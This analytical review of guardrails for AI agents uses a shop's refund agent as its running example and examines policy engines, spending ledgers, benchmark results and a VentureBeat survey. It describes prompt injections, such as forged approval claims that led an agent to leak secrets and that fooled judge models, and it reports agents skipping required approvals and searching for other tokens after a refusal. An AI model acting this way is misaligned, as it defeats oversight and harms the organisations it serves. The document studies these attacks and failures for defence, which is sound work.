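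Writing "never refund more than €200" in the agent's instructions makes the agent less likely to propose a €300 refund, but the instruction alone doesn't check the proposal if the agent makes it anyway. Prompts are still worth writing because fewer bad proposals mean fewer blocked tasks and approval requests.

When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one:

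v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Four rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.34. The formula for combining scores treats the rules as independent, which they often aren't. If all four respond to the same unfamiliar card, the true probability could be close to 0.1, and the engine might block a legitimate refund. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores together can block an action that no single rule would. They also lack the data to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation, so Kyvvu treats scores as ratings of severity. Most practical rules avoid these problems by returning only 0 or 1.

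The engine then lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers", for example by giving the agent a hint or asking a person. The organisation sets the thresholds to get as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. The objective has to include usefulness because an engine that blocked everything would never exceed the budget.

### Twenty refunds that each pass

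Suppose the European branch caps each refund at €200 and the daily total at €1,000. A run of fraudulent e-mails leads the agent to propose twenty refunds of €190. Each is below €200, so a check on the current call alone allows them all, and the shop pays out €3,800.

A rule that counts earlier refunds can limit the total. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, blocks a request before settlement if it would push the day's spending over the daily budget. With a budget of €1,000, five refunds of €190 would go through, for a total of €950. A sixth would bring the total to €1,140, so the system would block it and the other fourteen. The agent could still issue a refund of up to €50 that day.

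A more accurate check on each refund would not have helped. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that makes three $90 purchases. Each is under a $100 cap, but together they exceed a $250 daily limit. Even a perfect check on individual purchases passes all three, because the total can't be determined from any one purchase.

Kurady and colleagues also describe checks that run too early. An insurer's workflow finds $210,000 of past losses, which is below the $250,000 that would send the case to a manager. A later document adds $75,000, but the workflow doesn't repeat the check. The shop would make the same mistake if its engine approved a €190 refund and a later step added €15 for postage.

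To enforce a combined spending limit, all the agents have to share one running total. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol, lets one agent write a spending limit into the token it gives another. The limit applies to that token, and the token check does not include adding up what the holder has spent. If three agents each held a token for €1,000, they could spend €3,000 between them.

Simultaneous requests cause the problem that InfoQ described for transfers. After four refunds, the total is €760. If two agents each propose another €190 at the same moment, both checks start from €760, reach €950 and pass, but the actual total becomes €1,140. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a ledger that prevents this by reserving the amount before the action runs. The ledger checks the balance and records the reservation in one indivisible step, so the other agent's check starts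 from €950 and fails.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents reacting to the same price alert, for a company with an exposure limit of $250,000. With a $50,000 cap on each purchase and a separate cap on each agent's rate of buying, exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the shared ledger, no run exceeded the limit, but the ledger admitted only 14% of the purchases in the surge. They also tried a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once losses reach the limit. When the loss figures arrived late, exposure still reached 2.2 times the limit, because the breaker responded only after the money was spent.

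The ledger's guarantee holds only if it can identify which agent is spending, keeps one up-to-date balance, counts a repeated message only once and gets the cost of each action from a trusted source. Kyvvu's shared state doesn't fully provide an up-to-date balance because updates take time to reach every agent. Kaptein and colleagues concede that the engine may miss violations when many agents run at once.

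*Agenra* deducts from the agent's allowance before the tool runs and doesn't restore the amount if the call fails, whereas Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger can cancel a reservation. *Agenra*'s approach is safer for refunds, since a lost connection doesn't prove that the payment failed. But if it were applied to the daily total, repeated connection failures could use up the whole €1,000 without any customer being paid.

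The rule also has to define a day and a customer. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent could pay €950 just before and €950 just after. A rolling 24-hour window would prevent that. A limit on each customer works only if the shop can recognise someone who uses several accounts. Kurady and colleagues note that keeping more complete records doesn't solve this, because the system still adds up the wrong set of transactions.

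### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what any check of this kind could achieve at best. Ray's gate evaluates each proposed action before it takes effect, based on that action and the ones already carried out. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another. A gate enforces a rule if it never lets the rule be broken and never interferes with a sequence of actions that would have obeyed the rule.

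Ray starts with an ideal gate that receives every fact it needs without error. Such a gate can enforce only safety rules, as computer scientists call them. A sequence of actions that breaks a safety rule does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair it. The gate must also be able to detect that point from the history it keeps. The daily limit qualifies because the sixth refund breaks it. A rule against sending anything after a customer withdraws consent also qualifies.

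"Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" isn't a safety rule, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later. The gate therefore has to allow the refund, and if the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. In older theory, a monitor could hold the payment back until the confirmation came, but Ray's gate has to allow or block the refund immediately and can't undo it afterwards. The shop can get part of what it wants by changing the rule to "No new refund while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which is a safety rule and leaves at most one refund unconfirmed.

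The shop can't list its future customers, so a limit on each customer needs a new counter for each new customer. Applying the limit is still easy, but checking a set of rules in advance is harder, for instance to find out whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this question if rules may raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, so answering the question would mean predicting whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

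The question has a computable answer for a more restricted language, in which counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Daily caps for each customer fit these restrictions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's cancellable reservations don't fit directly, because a cancellation lowers the balance, so Ray's result doesn't guarantee that the shop could check reservation rules in advance.

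**Fallible judgment.** The facts available to the ideal gate aren't enough to enforce a rule such as "never e-mail personal data to an unapproved recipient". A model has to judge whether the text contains personal data, and it will sometimes miss a violation or block a legitimate message. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that, for any given rate of misses, the available information sets a minimum rate of false blocks. Asking a second model about the same e-mail may bring a poor judge closer to that minimum, but only new information, such as the recipient's record, can lower the minimum itself.

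Small error rates also add up. If a judge misses 2% of violations and an attacker makes 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 33%, assuming the errors are independent.

Ray shows how an organisation can use a sample of known violations to choose how strict the judge should be, so that the expected rate of unsafe tasks stays below a chosen target. The method doesn't depend on how the judge works, but future violations have to resemble the sample. The guarantee can also be useless, because a gate that blocks everything meets any target. With a 5% target, that was the result for all 23 judges Ray examined.

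Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically until a gate blocks them. Then one stops, while the other tries a different prohibited action, such as splitting a refused €300 refund into two of €150. The shop can't tell which kind of agent it has from logs collected without a gate. It can find out only by testing the agent with the gate switched on.

**Steered proposals.** An attacker who plants text for the judge to read makes future violations differ from the sample. If the text can raise the judge's miss rate by at most η at each step, a target of δ for a task of H steps weakens to δ + Hη. For example, with a 5% target, ten steps and an increase of two percentage points per step, the bound becomes 25%. An organisation that has verified that η is small enough can compensate with a stricter setting, though this causes more false blocks.

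Judges' miss rates may rise far too much for the guarantee to hold. When Ray added a short suffix claiming an administrator's approval, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Even with a 20-point rise, a 5% target miss rate gives no guarantee for a five-step task.

The €1,000 limit doesn't have this weakness, because the engine compares numbers from the shop's own records. An attacker can influence which refunds the agent proposes but can't make the engine accept €1,140 as within the limit. Ray proves these results separately, and no single theorem covers the combination the support agent faces of a fallible judge, irreversible effects, unlimited data and steering.

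### What written rules miss

Suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to refund €190 on each of five orders that arrived in perfect condition. Every rule allows these refunds, because they go to the original cards, each is below €200, and the total is below €1,000. The daily limit still caps the loss at €1,000 a day, but that could amount to €30,000 in a month if nobody noticed.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) finds the same weakness through formal analysis. It compares an agent under attack with a reference agent that follows the intended plan under the same monitor. When the attacked agent is insecure, the usual reason is a planted call that the monitor allows but the reference agent could never make. In file-management trials reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an external monitor rejected every forged authorisation, but researchers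 still induced deletions within the permitted scope in 31 of 42 trials. According to *Kairos*, the difficulty is that nobody can completely specify intent in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block a call will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

People also forget to write rules. In the *Agenra* example, the original rules allowed one message to Alice containing only public information but didn't require the text to come from the report, so the agent could send her unrelated public text instead. Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the text had to come from the step that removes private fields. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent put it through that step, so they needed another rule about what went in. Computer-checked proofs show that the core of their monitor applies the rules as written, but not that someone has written the right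 rules. The shop might limit refunds carefully and forget that the agent can also issue store credit.

A small change to existing rules can have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example involving deletions, adapted here to refunds. Suppose an agent has two single-use permits, one to refund order 4418 and one to refund order 4417. The engine checks them in that order and uses the first that fits. Someone then widens the permit for order 4418 to cover either order. If the agent refunds order 4417 first, it uses up the widened permit, so it can no longer refund order 4418 but can refund order 4417 again.

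Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the rules. They consider this assumption reasonable for the agents they had in mind but fragile, because an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn which sequences of actions pass. In an example from Anthropic, an agent got an authentication error and went looking for other tokens, which shows that a refusal can prompt a workaround even without long-term planning.

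One response is default deny, under which the engine blocks anything that no rule permits. If the shop later gives the agent a tool for store credit, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule allowing it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler apply a similar principle to costs, charging an unrecognised action at the rate of the most expensive type it could be. Default deny works well for forgotten tools, but it doesn't prevent the five refunds on undamaged orders, because the shop has permitted refunds. It also blocks legitimate requests that nobody anticipated, which creates pressure to write broader rules.

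Another response is to require approval for irreversible actions. *Kairos* separates changes to the owner's data from effects on outsiders. The system can make changes to the data in a staging area and discard them if a check fails. It can't recall a payment or an e-mail, so it has to hold these back until the check is complete. The shop could let the agent prepare refunds during the day and release them together after someone has looked at the list. Customers would wait a few hours, but the reviewer would notice twenty similar refunds much more easily on one page than in twenty separate requests.

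Approval can fail even when reviewers avoid the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. The reviewer may also lack the relevant facts. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a file starts with five facts that together call for closer review. After successive summaries, each reasonably faithful to the one before, only one of those facts remains, and a careful underwriter approves the case. The shop's reviewers should therefore see the original e-mail and order record instead of the agent's summary, though even then they may not be able to tell whether the kettle was broken.

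Isolation protects against some dangers that nobody foresaw. If the agent can connect to other systems only through the gateway, and the gateway connects it only to the order and payment systems, it can't reach the payroll system, even if no rule mentions payroll. The shop can reduce the remaining refund risk by lowering the daily limit, allowing refunds only to the original card or asking for a photograph of the damage, but each of these makes the agent less useful to customers with genuine complaints.

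## What experiments show about guardrails inside and outside the model

Experiments on agent guardrails usually report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes.

Several of the experiments use AgentDojo, a public benchmark whose agents handle bank accounts, travel bookings, office files and Slack messages. It tests them with prompt injections hidden in the data their tools return.

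### How well models hold up on their own

A model's training makes a large difference to how many attacks succeed. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) tested agents with no added defence on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 6.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist planted instructions. All three models are old by now, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that changing the model can prevent most of the successful attacks.

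*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which written instructions failed to stop an agent from leaking secrets. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, had access to classified files and e-mail, and was instructed in its prompt not to leak anything. One of the documents it read claimed that management had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside auditor, and the agent sent them in all five trials.

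Agents can also break rules when nobody is attacking them. In another experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, a team of agents answered questions about drug safety, such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. The agents had instructions to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US drug regulator's database. They skipped this step in all 15 runs and made 42 unauthorised queries.

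*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest in which players try to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, the policy engine allowed almost everything, so the model was in effect the only defence. Players won 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In 202 attempts the model never requested a transfer, while the policy engine blocked only five.

Even small failure rates add up when an attacker keeps trying. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 6.8%, at least one failure would be nearly certain. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than these figures suggest, and one who sends the same e-mail 100 times may do worse.

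Shi and colleagues tested three filter models that scan text for planted instructions. On AgentDojo, all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. The researchers suspect that such filters work well mainly on text that resembles their training data.

### Adding a check outside the model

Progent is a policy engine that blocks any action its rules don't explicitly allow. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. An ordinary program enforces the rules and checks whether each revision would give the agent more access. Any revision that would needs approval.

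With Progent added, only 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, down from 39.9%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Utility stayed about the same on both. Progent also helped the models that were already resistant, cutting Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, which is a good reason to use guardrails both inside and outside the model.

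Shi and colleagues got these results with a simulated careless user who approved every request for more access. That makes the test harder but removes Progent's formal guarantee that access can't grow without approval, so the remaining protection depended on how well a model wrote the rules. Even with revisions switched off, so that the rules came only from the user's request, the rate fell to 2.5%.

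When people reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. A tired employee might approve one they didn't recognize.

Palumbo and colleagues' system uses rules written in advance in Datalog, a logic language. It also tracks which earlier messages and files could have influenced each action. In the classified-files test, all three sets of rules they tried stopped the leak in every trial. The agent still completed the harmless task of e-mailing a colleague a summary of a quarterly report.

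One of those sets of rules would be useless to the shop because it blocks e-mail to outside addresses once the agent has read both untrusted text and sensitive data. The support agent reads a customer's e-mail and then the customer's order record, so the rules would always block its reply to the kettle complaint. The harmless task in the experiment didn't reveal this problem because the recipient was inside the company.

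A later version of the paper, where the system is called FORGE, includes a broader test on AgentDojo. The baseline agent already had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each tool call. Adding rules about where information came from cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but utility without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A different set of rules based on information-flow control left utility at 33.2%.

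| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the check | Attacks that succeeded with it | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| ASB, Shi and colleagues | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| Classified files, Palumbo and colleagues | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 with and without |
| AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% | 0.9% | Fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |

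The two AgentDojo tests used different set-ups, so they don't establish which system is better. One likely reason for the difference in utility is that Progent fits its rules to each task, while FORGE's are fixed beforehand. Fitting rules to the task preserves more of the agent's utility but requires trusting a model to write them.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tools that agents use. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which small programs called MCP servers offer operations such as reading files or searching the web. These servers often run with all the access of the person who started them. AgentBound requires each server to declare the files, networks and secrets it needs, then limits it to those.

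Bühler and colleagues ran several malicious servers, and access control blocked most of the threats in them. They left out attacks that only affect the model's reasoning or output, and they acknowledge that access control can't stop misuse of access that a server legitimately has.

### How compliance can be 93% with no violations

Palumbo and colleagues' system raised policy compliance in customer service from 48% to 93%, and the runs that used it had no policy violations. Compliance could be below 100% without any violations because the two figures measure different things.

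The experiment used six customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, three for an airline and three for a retailer. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight booked by accident, which the airline's policy doesn't cover, and keeps rewording the reason. In another, the agent has to change several orders and charge each change to the card originally used for that order. Three models each attempted every task five times with enforcement and five times without, for 90 runs in each condition.

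Agents passed 43 of 90 runs (48%) when the policy was only in their prompts, and 84 of 90 (93%) when the system enforced it. An agent must get the task right to pass, so a run can fail without a violation, which occurs only if the agent carries out an action that the rules forbid.

The six remaining failures were reasoning errors that broke no written rule. For example, an engine might stop an agent from charging the wrong card, and the agent might then give up without changing the order. That run would contain no violation, but the customer would still have the wrong order. An agent that did nothing would also commit no violations.

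The monitor blocks forbidden actions by design, so a violation would have meant that the monitor had a fault or that an action had bypassed it. Zero violations is therefore weak evidence of how useful the system is. The rise from 43 passes to 84 is better evidence, because it shows that agents often recovered after a refusal. Their prompts did not include the written policy, so they relied on the explanations that came with each refusal.

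But Palumbo and colleagues had picked the six tasks to provoke violations. For the later version of the paper, they ran all 164 airline and retail tasks four times per model, keeping the written policy in the prompt both with and without enforcement. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. These results are better estimates of what enforcement adds to everyday work, where many customers never ask for anything forbidden, though the first experiment is better evidence about difficult customers.

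In the drug-safety experiment, all 15 runs with enforcement complied, and every agent got approval before its queries went through. However, the simulated supervisor refused the first request and granted a later one, and the refusal message told agents to keep asking until they got approval. The result shows that software can make agents go through an approval step, but nobody in the experiment was deciding whether a query deserved approval.

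### What a run of zeros can prove

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a safeguard failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, 300 clean runs are therefore still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, though the estimate is poor for very small tests.

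| Test with no failures | Runs | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Classified files, for each set of rules | 5 | 45% |
| Drug-safety questions | 15 | 18% |
| Six airline and retail tasks | 90 | 3.3% |
| Simulated buying surge with a shared ledger | 300 | 1.0% |
| Hardest level of the banking contest | 879 | 0.34% |

These limits assume that the runs are independent and resemble the situations an agent will meet in use. The 90 airline and retail runs cover only six situations, each repeated 15 times, so they provide less evidence about other situations than the table suggests.

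Fixed rules also complicate the statistics. An engine that applies "no refund above €200" will refuse a €300 refund every time, so one run is enough to establish that, not 300. Repeating the test won't reveal a way around the engine or a gap in the rules.

The banking contest has the lowest limit in the table but is probably the least informative test there. Nobody won at its hardest level in 879 attempts, despite a $5,000 prize. But Uchibeke describes the policy at that level as granting "zero capabilities" with a limit of $0, so the agent couldn't have made a legitimate transfer either. Disconnecting it from the bank would have given the same result.

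The contest shows that persuading the model isn't enough to get a transfer through. Some players convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and it requested the transfer, but the engine still refused, which confirms that the separation works. But the contest doesn't show how much fraud a shop would let through, or how many honest customers it would turn away, with a refund limit of €100 rather than €200.

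### Fixed rules compared with a model's judgment

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared fixed rules with a model by giving the same facts to a set of logic rules, hand-written Python code and an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Each decided whether to admit a tool before use, and later whether to allow particular actions during a task.

The test of the first decision used eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real open-source tools. The malicious versions kept the ordinary functions and descriptions but did something extra, such as copying database records to an outside server. The table gives the results when the judges received all the available evidence, including an analysis of each tool's source code.

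| Judge | Malicious tools rejected, out of 8 | Harmless tools wrongly rejected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 | 2 |
| Hand-written code | 8 | 5 |
| Language model | 7 | 2 |

Here the model was less obstructive than the hand-written code, but it missed one malicious tool that the code caught. The model did exactly as well as the logic rules. A company that needs its tools to work might reasonably prefer the model to the code, especially since the missed tool got only restricted access.

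More evidence didn't always improve the decisions. Without the source-code analysis, all three judges rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. The analysis exposed more malicious behaviour, but it also showed that some harmless tools had alarming capabilities. One of these tools controls a computer's terminal, so it has to be able to run commands.

The model did worse when it was given only the tools' descriptions. It rejected none of the tools, though it issued warnings about five of the malicious ones. The logic rules rejected five malicious tools from the same descriptions, but also five harmless ones.

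In 20 tests of actions during tasks, all three judges made the right decision every time. Ravindran and Deochake then removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt, and it got 15 of the 20 right, blocking four actions it should have allowed and allowing one it should have blocked. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions from the hand-written code, the code got 16 right. It still judged individual actions correctly but missed four dangerous sequences.

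In one such sequence, an agent reads a customer database and later updates a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This can move private records to an outside service. These results suggest that a complete policy matters more than whether a model or a program applies it.

That conclusion holds only under the test's conditions, where the model received a tidy list of facts and no text from an attacker trying to influence it. A model reading raw e-mails would probably be much less dependable, because a false claim of approval easily misled most of the judges in Ray's experiments. Ravindran and Deochake also say that they designed the 20 tests together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the rules work as intended.

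### Delay and the work of writing rules

Checking a rule takes too little time to matter to someone waiting for a refund. AgentBound added 0.6 milliseconds on average. FORGE's monitor typically took less than a millisecond per decision in the customer-service tests. The engine in the banking contest runs as a cloud service and took a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting network time. Running it locally took longer, 174 milliseconds, because each check started a new Python process.

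Refusals cause longer delays, because the agent has to read the explanation and try something else. In the first version of the drug-safety experiment, enforcement raised the average time from 65.8 to 102.5 seconds. Agents attempted a query, were refused, asked for approval and tried again. Palumbo and colleagues counted 110 blocked calls in 15 runs. In the classified-files test, one agent repeatedly tried to send the same forbidden e-mail. On the full set of customer-service tasks, where refusals were rarer, the median time rose by less than 7%.

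Writing the rules takes more effort than running them. The airline and retail policies each contain hundreds of lines of English that somebody has to translate into logic. A language model can help, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may leave out a condition or invent one, so people have to check the translation before using it. Ravindran and Deochake likewise found that computing time was negligible compared with the work of designing rules, finding exceptions and testing the results.

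AgentBound automates part of this work by generating a tool's list of permissions from its source code. Bühler and colleagues collected 296 popular MCP servers and sent 96 generated lists to the developers for review. According to the developers who replied, 80.9% of the lists were correct as they stood, which leaves about one in five to fix. People tend to notice when a list omits a needed permission, because the tool breaks, but an unneeded permission causes no problem until an attacker uses it.

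Progent needs the least preparation because a model writes the rules for each task. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the revisions to those rules would have given the agent more access and so needed approval. Reviewing only those would be far less work for a person than approving every tool call, and the person might take the requests more seriously because they are rare.

### Attackers who adapt and researchers who test their own systems

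The builders of all five systems ran the main tests themselves. Uchibeke discloses having founded the company that develops the banking contest's engine. Builders know their systems well and can run demanding tests, but they also choose the tasks, write the rules and decide which attacks count.

Shi and colleagues, for instance, excluded two AgentDojo attacks meant to make a travel agent choose a different legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel's information could mislead a person in the same way. That's a fair reason to leave the attacks out of a test of access control, but an agent's owner still has to worry about them. The shop has the same problem with refunds for undamaged orders.

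Fixed attacks are a bigger weakness, because a benchmark written before a defence existed can't contain attacks designed to defeat it. Palumbo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past all 12 published defences they tried, typically more than 90% of the time. They use this result to argue against relying on detectors and special training, but it is also a reason to be cautious about low attack success rates in general, including those in their own tests.

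Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against adaptive attacks. A model revises Progent's rules, so an attacker can plant text that asks that model for more access. The researchers tried two hand-written attacks of this kind and one automated method, again with an approver that always said yes. The attacks succeeded only slightly more often than before. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark results alone, although several of the same researchers had built the automated attacker.

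The banking contest is the only one of these tests in which strangers attacked the system for money. They could change their approach after each refusal, as real thieves would. But they chose which level to attempt, so the groups at the easiest and hardest levels may have differed. They also didn't have the policy's text, and most tried persuasion instead of looking for a technical way around the engine. A more useful contest would publish a realistic policy, perhaps the shop's €200 cap and €1,000 daily limit, and measure both the money stolen and the number of honest customers refused.

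## How satisfied organisations say they are with vendor safeguards

In June 2026, the news outlet VentureBeat asked companies how satisfied they were with their agent security tools. *The agent security gap* reports an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, though more than half of the companies had already had a security incident involving an agent or narrowly avoided one.

### The June survey

The 107 respondents chose to take part, and all work for organisations with more than 100 employees. Of the respondents, 45% make the final decision on AI purchases and another 30% recommend or influence them. About two-thirds of the organisations have 101 to 1,000 employees, and 7% have more than 10,000.

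Most respondents protect their agents with products from a model provider or cloud host. OpenAI's guardrails were the most common, in use at 51% of the organisations, followed by Google's and Microsoft's cloud controls and Anthropic's controls for managed agents. 82% named a product of this kind as their primary layer of security. Each specialist product, such as Zenity or Cisco AI Defense, had a share in the low single digits, and 5% of organisations had no dedicated tools.

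Only 82 of the 107 respondents rated their satisfaction. They gave their tools an average of 4.2 overall and 4.1 on value for money. The average was 4.36 at organisations with up to 1,000 employees and 3.97 at larger ones.

In all, 54% reported a confirmed incident (18%) or a near miss (36%), where the problem was discovered before it did harm. Another 42% reported neither, and the rest either had no agents in production or didn't track such events.

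In VentureBeat's survey, 47% of the organisations said they monitor what their agents do and 49% said they enforce limited permissions while the agents run, but only 30% isolate their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. Credential sharing occurs somewhere in 69% of the organisations. Only 35% think their AI defences are ahead of attackers who use AI, and 59% plan to adopt a new, additional or replacement security product within a year.

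### What a sample of 107 can show

Even a random sample can differ from the wider population by chance. For a percentage p from n respondents, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 54% of 107 respondents, that is about 9 points either way, or roughly 45% to 63%. The published 54% may be slightly high, because other percentages in the report imply that 57 organisations (53.3%) had an incident or near miss. VentureBeat probably added two rounded figures.

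The formula accounts only for random error, and this sample wasn't random. A company that has just had an incident may be more eager to answer questions about agent security, or more reluctant to admit what happened. VentureBeat reasonably calls the results directional.

The mean satisfaction score, 4.2 on a five-point scale, describes the respondents fairly reliably. It comes from 82 answers, and even if the 25 people who skipped the question had all given the lowest possible rating, the mean would have been about 3.5. The margin of error from chance can't be much above 0.35, however widely the answers vary.

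Comparisons between groups are much less reliable because the groups are small. The table shows the main comparisons. The group sizes in its last four rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss, with credential sharing and with separate identities | 47 of 74 (63.5%) | 9 of 22 (40.9%) | 23 (−1 to +46) |
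| Incident or near miss, larger and smaller organisations | 22 of 35 (63%) | 35 of 72 (49%) | 14 (−6 to +34) |
| Sandboxes for high-risk agents, smaller and larger organisations | 25 of 72 (35%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 (−2 to +32) |
| Plan to adopt, add or replace tools within 90 days, with and without an incident or near miss | 24 of 57 (42.1%) | 7 of 50 (14.0%) | 28 (+12 to +44) |
| Think attackers are ahead, with and without an incident or near miss | 19 of 57 (33.3%) | 4 of 50 (8.0%) | 25 (+11 to +40) |

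If an interval includes zero, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference. The 23-point gap between organisations with and without credential sharing falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although VentureBeat writes that it "suggests significance". The true gap could be very large or nonexistent. There are good technical reasons to give each agent its own credentials, but this survey adds only weak support for doing so.

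About 34 organisations said that every agent has its own limited identity, but the smaller group in that comparison includes only 22 of them. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the other dozen probably also chose one that described sharing. Some may have different arrangements in different departments, and others may not know how their agents log in. Even if the gap is real, sharing may not cause it, because a company with many agents has more opportunities both to share credentials and to have something go wrong.

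The last two differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance. Organisations that had an incident or near miss were more likely to be planning a purchase soon and were more pessimistic about attackers. Ten of the 19 with a confirmed incident planned to adopt, add or replace tools within 90 days.

The 0.39-point gap in average satisfaction between smaller and larger organisations is close to the margin of error. VentureBeat does not report the spread of the ratings, so the margin can only be estimated. Assuming about two-thirds of the raters come from smaller organisations, the margin is 0.37 points if ratings typically differ from the average by 0.8 points. If they typically differ by a full point, the margin is 0.46 and the gap could be due to chance.

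### What the score measures

VentureBeat asked organisations to rate their current agent security tools as a whole, so the 4.2 covers more than provider safeguards. Suppose the support agent's shop uses OpenAI's filter for planted instructions, AWS's gateway and its own €200 cap on refunds. Its manager would give all three a single rating, which might be high because the cap works well, even if the filter misses most attacks. Since 82% of respondents named a provider's or cloud host's product as their primary layer, these products presumably account for much of the score, but nobody can tell how much.

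VentureBeat's term for these products, "provider-native", also covers very different controls. It includes both a company that enforces its own rules through a cloud host's gateway and one that relies on a filter in front of the model, though only the first might have independent enforcement. The score therefore doesn't show whether buyers prefer provider safeguards to independent ones.

Some of the systems that respondents called agents may not be agents, either. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* summarises five surveys that the outlet ran in June, including this one. In the survey on coordinating agents, 71% of the 101 respondents said that a quarter or fewer of their deployed agents could complete multi-step work on their own. The security survey may have had different respondents, but if their companies are similar, many of them were rating the security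 of something close to a chatbot. A chatbot is easy to keep safe if every answer goes to a person before anything happens, so a high rating in that setting is a poor guide to how the same tools would handle an agent with a payment token.

Managers can rate a tool only on what they notice, such as how long it took to set up, what it costs and how often it blocked a legitimate refund. They may not notice a successful attack, because fraudulent refunds that stay within the limits look ordinary in the log, and so they have no reason to lower the rating. Many respondents also helped to choose the tools they were rating, which probably made their ratings more favourable.

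This fits VentureBeat's explanation that the satisfaction comes more from convenience than from proof that the tools can keep a rogue agent contained. That is a reasonable guess, but the published results don't include respondents' reasons for their ratings.

### False comfort or another layer

VentureBeat calls the high satisfaction rating "a false comfort in the making" because more than half of the organisations have had an incident or near miss, most share credentials, and 59% plan to change their tools.

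The survey's 59% includes organisations that plan to add a product as well as those that plan to drop one, so it doesn't support the word "replace". An organisation that was completely satisfied with OpenAI's filter but planned to put a gateway behind it would be included in the 59%.

The products respondents are considering also suggest that their stated satisfaction with the big providers is sincere, since people who had lost faith in those providers would be unlikely to put them at the top of their lists. OpenAI's products were on 34% of respondents' lists, Google's on 30%, Anthropic's on 29% and Microsoft's Azure on 25%. Specialist vendors such as Cloudflare and Okta had shares in the mid to high single digits, above their current use but far below the big providers.

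The 59% figure for security is near the bottom of the range across VentureBeat's five June surveys. Between 57% and 68% of organisations planned to switch or add vendors within a year, including vendors of software that coordinates agents or supplies them with business data. Companies seem to be looking for new vendors for every kind of agent software, as one would expect in such a young market. VentureBeat acknowledges that it didn't ask whether the spending would move towards the big platforms or away from them.

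Adding layers is therefore the better explanation of what buyers think. VentureBeat's worry about protection is harder to dismiss, because the planned purchases don't match the weaknesses that respondents reported. Only 12% were considering a product for managing agents' identities, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Among organisations that shared credentials and had already had an incident, the figure was about 10%. A company can stop sharing credentials without buying anything, by issuing separate tokens in its existing systems. But spending on agents is also modest. 34% of organisations devote 5% or less of their security budget to it, and 24% devote more than 10%.

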